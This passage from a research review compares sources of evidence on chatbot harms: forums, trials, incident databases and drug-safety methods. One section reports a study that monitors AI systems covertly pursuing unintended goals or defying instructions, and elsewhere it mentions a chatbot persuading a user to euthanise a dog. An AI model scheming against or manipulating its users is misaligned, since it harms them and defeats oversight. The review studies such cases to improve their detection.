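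A follow-up survey can better establish the order of events. *Living with AI Companions* (2026) surveyed 1,182 Character.AI users and 439 of them again about a year later. Sustained companionship predicted lower well-being, apparently because people spent less time with other people. Nearly two thirds of the original group did not return, and a statistical correction can only partly make up for that. A quarter of those who returned had stopped using chatbots, a larger share than someone who had read only r/ChatbotAddiction might expect.

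### Randomised trials

A randomised trial can separate a chatbot's effects from differences in the kind of people who choose to use it. After their survey, Kirk and colleagues had the 2,028 adults talk to a chatbot for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. They created five versions of the chatbot by adjusting the internal workings of an open model, Llama 3.1 70B. The warmest version joked, expressed emotions and claimed to have had human experiences, while the coldest was formal and distant. They randomly assigned each person to one version and to discussing either personal matters or British politics.

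The warm versions were more engaging, but their advantage shrank from 11 points out of 100 in the first session to four in the twentieth. Their effect on attachment grew over the same period. People with warm chatbots felt sadder when conversations ended, by six points on average, and were more eager to seek AI companionship in future. Warmth had no measurable effect on depression, anxiety, loneliness or general well-being. The estimate for emotional health was precise enough to rule out all but a tiny average effect.

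About 23% of participants came to want the chatbot more and like it less over the month, which the researchers treat as an early sign of dependency. They estimate that giving 23 people a warm chatbot instead of a cold one produces one more person with this pattern. Their figures work out to rates of about 25% among people with warm chatbots and 21% among those with cold ones, so most cases have causes other than warmth, possibly including ordinary fluctuations in how people answer questionnaires. The pattern also falls well short of emotional dependence, since it does not require any damage to the person's life.

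The trial compared kinds of chatbot, so it is weaker evidence on whether to use one at all. It had a comparison group that chatted only once, but the researchers did not assign people to that group at random. Relative to that group, a month of personal conversations was associated with no difference in emotional health, and a month of political conversations with a slight improvement.

Two other trials had different results. The New York Times' *What OpenAI Did When ChatGPT Users Lost Touch With Reality* describes a month-long study of 981 people by OpenAI and MIT, in which the heaviest users of ChatGPT had the worst mental and social outcomes. The study did not assign people to heavy use, so this finding has the same weakness as a survey. *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026) reports on a 21-day trial in which 183 people either chatted daily with an AI companion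 or played word games. Four weeks later, the word games had proved more habit-forming. This is evidence against the idea that companions are habit-forming for everyone who tries them, although a word-game habit rarely leads people to lose friends.

### Where the sources agree and conflict

All the sources that observe users find that some become attached to chatbots. Forum users might be unusual, but the UK trial drew on the general population, and 44% of its participants chose to spend extra time saying goodbye to the chatbot at the end. The sources contain little evidence that attachment usually leads to serious harm. In the donated chats, most conversations with signs of overreliance showed no harm, and among forum posts selected for discussing addiction, only about a fifth clearly described impairment.

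The published rates conflict much less than they seem to. OpenAI looked for attachment at the expense of relationships, well-being or obligations among everyone using a general assistant, and found a rate of 0.15%. Nguyen and colleagues found 63.2%, but they counted any of 14 behaviours, some of them harmless, among volunteers who already used companion apps. If OpenAI used their codebook, its figure would certainly rise, but probably not close to 63%, because most people don't use ChatGPT for company.

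Differences in definition do not explain why surveys and the largest trial conflict on well-being. Surveys link using chatbots for companionship to lower well-being, but the trial found that a month with a warm chatbot did no more harm than a month with a cold one. Unhappy people may be more likely to seek companions. But harm may also require more than a month of use or more than ten minutes a day, or it may affect too few people to show up in an average. Forum posts describe long, heavy use, so the trial does not refute them. A better test would randomly offer half of a group of heavy users help cutting down and follow everyone for a year.

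| Source | What it shows best | What its percentages are a share of | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forums and app reviews | Harm as users experience it, including unexpected kinds and effects outside the chat | Posts or reviews that people chose to write | Users who say nothing, and manipulation they don't notice or resent |
| Laboratory tests | How a model replies to known prompts | Prompts or simulated conversations | Real users, and effects that build up over months |
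| Audits of live apps | How a product behaves at a chosen moment, such as a goodbye | Staged attempts | How often real users reach that moment, and what it does to them |
| Donated chats | Both sides of real conversations | Conversations or turns from volunteers | People who refuse, and harm they never mention to the chatbot |
| Company logs | Rare events across a whole product | Users, messages or conversations in a set period | Life outside the chat, and any check by outsiders |
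| Surveys | How common a use or feeling is | People who answered | Behaviour they forget or hide, and usually the cause |
| Randomised trials | Average effects of a chatbot or one of its features | Participants assigned to each version | Rare harm, heavy use and effects that take years |

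## Comparing forum evidence with incident databases

Each entry in an incident database describes an event in which an AI system allegedly caused or nearly caused harm. Most entries start from a news story, so a case usually appears only after someone has told a journalist, a court or a regulator about it. People can post on a forum without involving any of these. The databases therefore cover deaths and lawsuits better than the slow, private harms that people describe on r/ChatbotAddiction.

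### How the two main databases work

The AI Incident Database accepts submissions from anyone, and human editors decide what to include. Atherton and McGregor (2026), in *Editorial and Research Guide for the AI Incident Database*, define an incident as "an alleged harm or near harm event" involving an AI system. Editors ask five questions about each submission:

- Was there a specific event?
- Can they identify an AI system?
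- Did that system help to cause the event?
- Was there harm or a credible near miss?
- Does at least one source support the essential facts?

The AI Incident Database groups reports about the same event under one entry. It had 6,173 reports by May 2026 (AI Incident Database, *Our First 6,173 AI Incident Reports*, 2026). Mengesha, Owen and colleagues counted 1,460 incidents at around the same time and found that 123 named contributors had made 84% of the submissions (*A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring*, 2026), so the database depends heavily on what a small group of people happen to read.

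The OECD's *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* describes an almost fully automated monitor. A news service processes more than 150,000 articles a day and groups those about the same event. Language models then sort the events that concern AI into incidents (which led to harm), hazards (which plausibly could have) and unrelated events. By mid-2026 the monitor listed 9,218 incidents and 5,312 hazards.

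Some of that larger total is duplication. The monitor adds articles to an event for only four days. Coverage of a death or a lawsuit can go on for years, and later articles are likely to become a new entry. Mengesha and colleagues searched the monitor for US cases in which a chatbot had encouraged self-harm or failed to discourage it. They found eight matches for 2024 and 77 for 2025. After they removed duplicates and general articles about the problem, one individual case remained for 2024 and three for 2025.

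Neither database establishes that an allegation is true. The AI Incident Database's editors check that the sources support an entry but do not rule on disputed facts, and the OECD does not verify the news stories it uses.

Even so, an entry in the AI Incident Database contains much that a forum post lacks. Editors record the date of the event, the product, its developer, who was using it and who was harmed. They also attach sources that other researchers can read, which may include a court filing or a regulator's report. Editors can add later developments, such as a correction or a settlement, whereas most forum posts describe the situation only on the day of writing.

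### Why slow and private harms rarely get in

Mengesha and colleagues describe six filters between a harm and a database entry. Someone must notice the harm, attribute it to AI, record it and report it. The database must then pick up the report, and the event must fit its definition of an incident. The losses compound, so if half of the cases reaching each filter passed it, fewer than 2% would enter the database.

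Incident databases most easily capture sudden, dramatic and unfamiliar events in English-speaking countries. They are less likely to record the case of someone who gradually stops seeing friends over a year of talking to a chatbot, because there is no single event to report and perhaps nobody else knows the reason.

Under the AI Incident Database's rules, editors can accept cases of repeated harmful interactions and psychological injury. But first-hand social media posts rank last among the four kinds of source they prefer for a new entry, and they use them mainly when no other direct evidence exists. If researchers found the same complaint in 500 posts but could not identify individual events, editors would file the study as an "issue" (the database's label for a hazard without a specific incident), which would not add to the incident count.

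News value also distorts trends. News outlets cover the first lawsuit of its kind widely but may ignore the fiftieth, so a database can make a harm seem to decline as it becomes more common. The OECD's *Trends in AI incidents and hazards reported by the media* sensibly treats the monitor's data as a record of media coverage. It sorts the reports into 14 themes and tracks how each theme's share of coverage changes.

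### Studies that compare sources

In *A Closer Look at the Existing Risks of Generative AI*, Li, Bickersteth and colleagues (2025) coded 499 incidents from the AI Incident Database and AIAAIC, a similar catalogue. Most of the incidents harmed people who were not using the AI system, such as the subject of a faked nude picture. Malicious use contributed to 198 of the 499 incidents, or 40%.

Reddit shows the reverse pattern. In the Google-led study of 575,000 posts, more than 70% concerned harm to the person posting. Both findings can be correct because the sources attract different cases. A company that loses money to a deepfake of its own executive usually makes a better news story than someone who cannot stop talking to a chatbot, but the chatbot user may well write about it on Reddit.

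Li and colleagues acknowledge that harms that build up gradually are unlikely to appear in their data. They add that some of these, including addiction and isolation, may fall mainly on users. The finding that users suffer relatively little harm may therefore be partly due to the choice of source.

The totals also include some undocumented harm, because the coders assumed the worst case when a report did not show whether anyone had been hurt. In one incident, a chatbot persuaded a user to have their dog put down, and the coders assumed the decision had been wrong.

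*The AI Model Risk Catalog* (Rao, Šćepanović and colleagues, 2025) compares incidents in the AI Incident Database with the risks that developers and researchers warn about. A language model sorted 869 incidents and developers' warnings about models on Hugging Face into the categories of the MIT AI Risk Repository. The risks that researchers had described in published work came from the repository itself, where people had already sorted them by hand.

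| Category | Developers' warnings | Researchers' risks | Recorded incidents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Malicious use | 4% | 17% | 22% |
| Misinformation | 10% | 6% | 13% |
| Privacy and security | 3% | 12% | 8% |
| Overreliance and human agency | 0.6% | 7% | 2% |

The last row is the closest to emotional dependence, although it also covers other problems, such as unsafe reliance on AI at work. It accounts for two per cent of the 869 incidents, or about 17. Rao and colleagues regard researchers' concern about this category as forward-looking, because some harms take a long time to appear and rarely make the news. The concern would seem excessive if the database measured real-world harm accurately.

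They are less cautious about malicious use and misinformation, where they conclude that both developers and researchers have blind spots. News bias could explain part of this gap too, since newspapers tend to cover stories like a deepfake of a politician.

The columns also count different things. Researchers list each type of risk once, however often it happens, while the database counts individual events. The developers' column includes copied text, and 96% of the risk sections on Hugging Face were exact duplicates of others. A better test would apply the same codebook to forum posts, app reviews and database entries about one product, such as Character.AI, from the same year.

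### What a rising count can mean

The number of recorded incidents depends on three quantities:

recorded incidents = amount of use × harm per use × share of harms that reach the record

Suppose an app doubles its number of users and halves its rate of harm per user in the same year, while press coverage triples the share of cases that become known. The number of known cases triples (2 × 0.5 × 3), although the app has become safer.

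In *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (2026), Abraham, Chen and colleagues point out that public health agencies have long faced this problem. The number of recorded cases of a disease depends partly on how many people get tested, so agencies adjust for testing, delays and the size of the population at risk.

Abraham and colleagues used self-driving cars to check the AI Incident Database, because California requires companies that test these cars to report every collision and the miles driven. From January 2019 to February 2025, the monthly number of incidents in the database had almost no relationship to the number of official collision reports (correlation 0.123). The researchers also used each source to assign every month to one of six phases, such as "rapid expansion", and the two sets of phases agreed barely more often than they would by chance (kappa 0.062).

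The exact figures may need correcting, because the paper counts 85 months in a period of only 74. The test was also somewhat unfair to the database, which seems to have included incidents outside California and incidents involving human-supervised cars. Still, if news reports track car crashes this poorly, they are unlikely to be better at tracking distress that nobody else sees.

Mengesha and colleagues, for example, estimated how many conversations US users had with chatbots about suicide or self-harm, and in how many of them the chatbot encouraged self-harm or failed to discourage it.

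| | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Conversations about suicide or self-harm | 4 million | 12 million |
| Conversations with a bad reply | 2.4 million | 4 million |
| Share with a bad reply | 60% | 33% |
| Matching entries in the AI Incident Database | 2 | 12 |

By these estimates, the share of bad replies fell by almost half while the number of database entries rose sixfold. The estimated totals are probably much too high, because they apply OpenAI's scores on a set of challenging test conversations to every such conversation with every chatbot. The direction of the trend is more believable, since OpenAI's scores improved during 2025. But after allowing for errors in their inputs, Mengesha and colleagues estimated only a 59% probability that use had grown while harm per conversation had fallen.

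### Monitoring conversations shared on X

Researchers can use evidence that users publish themselves, without waiting for a news story. For *Scheming in the wild*, Shaffer Shane, Mylius and Hobbs (2026) collected conversations with AI systems that people had shared on X, formerly Twitter. The team, from the Centre for Long-Term Resilience in London, looked for scheming, which it defines as a system covertly pursuing goals that its user or developer did not intend. It also counted related behaviour, such as openly acting against instructions.

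The team collected posts from 12 October 2025 to 12 March 2026. Each post had to mention AI, include a word suggesting scheming or alarm, and contain an image or a link to a shared chat.

| Stage | Number left |
|---|---|
| Posts collected | 3,391,950 |
| Posts kept by a cheap model told to favour recall | 183,420 |
| Posts that Claude Opus 4.6 scored at least 5 out of 9 for evidence | 895 |
| Separate incidents after merging posts about the same event | 698 |

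This approach combines some strengths of forums and databases. The accounts come directly from users and appear quickly, and each incident has a date and usually a named system and a visible exchange. Shaffer Shane and colleagues report that the AI Incident Database contained only a small fraction of the incidents they found. Like those from r/replika, the screenshots are easy to stage or crop, and the team relied mainly on instructions to the model to screen out implausible ones.

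To check the scoring, two experts and nine models scored the same 52 posts. The experts' agreement with each other was 0.70 on weighted kappa, which penalises large differences more than small ones. Claude Opus 4.6 reached 0.77 against the experts' combined scores. The team chose it because it did best on those 52 posts, so its agreement with experts on new posts would probably be a little lower.

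A test on 52 selected posts is also weak evidence of how often the model raises false alarms in the full collection, where only about one post in 200 scored 5 or more. If the model gave such a score to one in 500 of the posts that didn't merit it, about 365 of the 895 high-scoring posts would be false alarms. Reading a random 200 of the 895 by hand would show whether this had happened.

The study team found 65 incidents in the first month and 319 in the last, a 4.9-fold rise. Over the same period, posts that passed the first screening rose 1.7-fold, and negative posts about AI in general rose 1.3-fold.

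This comparison makes it unlikely that the increase came simply from people posting more about AI misbehaving, but it does not rule out a change in how they reported it. The score depends on the quality of the evidence, so a post with a clear screenshot can pass the threshold when a vague description of the same behaviour would not. Of the 698 incidents, 516 (74%) scored exactly 5, so a small improvement in the screenshots people shared could have added many incidents to the count.

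Use was also changing, as several new AI agents came out during those months. An agent that edits files or sends email has more opportunities to misbehave than a chatbot that only talks. Dividing by the 1.7-fold rise in discussion leaves a 2.9-fold rise. A doubling in the number of people using agents, combined with a 45% increase in how likely users who saw something odd were to post a clear screenshot, would explain all of that remaining rise without any change in the agents' behaviour. Shaffer Shane and colleagues accept that wider use or changes in reporting could be responsible.

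A better comparison would use screenshots of ordinary mistakes by agents, such as code that does not run. Posts about those should also increase as more people use agents and share screenshots. If incidents of scheming rose much faster than ordinary mistakes, a change in the systems would be a more convincing explanation. The team could also check whether the rise was as steep among the 182 incidents that scored 6 or more.

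The method works best for behaviour visible in a single exchange. It would be much less useful for emotional dependence, which a screenshot rarely shows.

### Methods from drug safety

Drug regulators have worked with incomplete reports from patients for decades. In Britain, patients can report suspected side effects through the Yellow Card scheme, which Shaffer Shane and colleagues cite as a precedent. Any single report may be wrong, but a cluster of similar ones may justify an investigation.

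A standard way to find such clusters is the reporting odds ratio. It compares how often a harm comes up in reports about one product with how often it comes up in reports about others. Here is an invented example with complaints about companion apps:

| | Mention the harm | Do not mention it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| App A | 40 | 960 | 1,000 |
| All other apps | 60 | 8,940 | 9,000 |

The ratio is (40/960) / (60/8,940), or about 6.2, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 4.1 to 9.3, so chance alone is a poor explanation for the difference.

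The ratio is useful because it does not require the number of users, which companies rarely publish. If App A doubled its users and received twice as many complaints of every kind, the ratio would stay the same.

The ratio depends on what else people complain about. If a billing error brought in 1,000 extra complaints about App A, the ratio would fall to about 3.0 even though the app was no safer. A news story about the harm could raise the ratio even if the app was no more dangerous. A high ratio is a reason to investigate, but it does not measure how dangerous a product is.

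Drug safety researchers have also tried this kind of screening on social media. WEB-RADR, a European project that ended in 2017, found that statistical screening of Twitter and Facebook posts performed poorly, and did not recommend it as a general substitute for established methods. The project found more promise in narrow areas such as drug misuse and exposure during pregnancy.

Dependence on a chatbot may be closer to those exceptions, because people may hide it from family and doctors, and there is no equivalent of the Yellow Card scheme for reporting it. A company can also change a chatbot overnight, unlike a tablet, whose ingredients stay the same, so researchers need to calculate the ratio separately for each version.

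### From a cluster of posts to a verified incident

Suppose that within a week, 30 people post that a companion app has started begging them not to log off. Researchers could investigate in six steps:

1. Compare the complaint's frequency with that for similar apps and with earlier months, counting each author once.
2. Read every post, set aside those that repeat someone else's story, and note the dates and app versions.
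3. With an ethics board's approval, ask some of the adult authors for a share link, a screen recording or a copy of their data.
4. Say goodbye to the live app several hundred times and record how often it begs.
5. Send the results to the company and ask what changed. A regulator with the power to do so could demand the logs.
6. Submit well-documented individual cases to the AI Incident Database as incidents, and the wider pattern as an issue.

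The first two steps might take a few days, and the fourth would establish how the app behaves now. If the company has already withdrawn the update, the researchers must rely on saved conversations or the company's logs. They would need further evidence, such as medical records or a relative's account, to show that a particular user was harmed, and it would be harder still to show that the app caused the harm. Anyone who calls an incident "verified" should therefore specify whether they mean the behaviour, the harm or the cause.

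The sixth step carries a risk for the people who posted. The AI Incident Database's editors preserve the full text of each source, so submitting a Reddit post could create a searchable copy that remains after the author deletes the original. Submitting the researchers' own published account, with the posts paraphrased, would be safer.

Reports can be useful before anyone has verified them. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (Wei and Heim, 2025) counts near misses as incidents, and lists finding new risks and testing safeguards among the uses of incident reports. Companies also have a practical reason to listen to users. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) cites a study of cloud services for generative AI in which people, rather than automated monitors, reported 38.3% of incidents.

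### What companies must report

The EU's AI Act requires providers of high-risk AI systems to report serious incidents to national authorities. Sidhu and colleagues give the deadlines as two days for serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, ten days for a death and 15 days for other cases. Serious harm to someone's health counts as a serious incident, which might cover a psychiatric crisis but probably not the loss of friendships over a year. Many companion chatbots may also fall outside the high-risk category, which focuses on uses such as hiring, education and policing.

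An amendment in force since July 2026 postponed the EU AI Act's duties for high-risk systems to December 2027 and August 2028, according to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). Reports about those systems will probably be scarce until then. Providers of the most capable general-purpose models must also report serious incidents to the EU's AI Office. Mengesha and colleagues note that the Act does not require authorities to combine or publish the reports they receive.

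In the US, California requires a few leading AI developers to report "critical safety incidents", such as losing control of a model in a way that kills or injures someone. They must report within 15 days, or within 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. New York's law, which takes effect in 2027, uses the same definition. Emotional dependence on a chatbot would not count as a critical safety incident under either law.

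Mengesha and colleagues found no other jurisdiction that required AI-specific incident reports as of May 2026. Americans can complain about a chatbot to the Federal Trade Commission or a state attorney general, but these are general consumer channels. A public scheme like Yellow Card could ask users for the product, version, date and relevant part of the conversation. Investigators could also contact them with further questions, which is rarely possible with an old post from an anonymous account.
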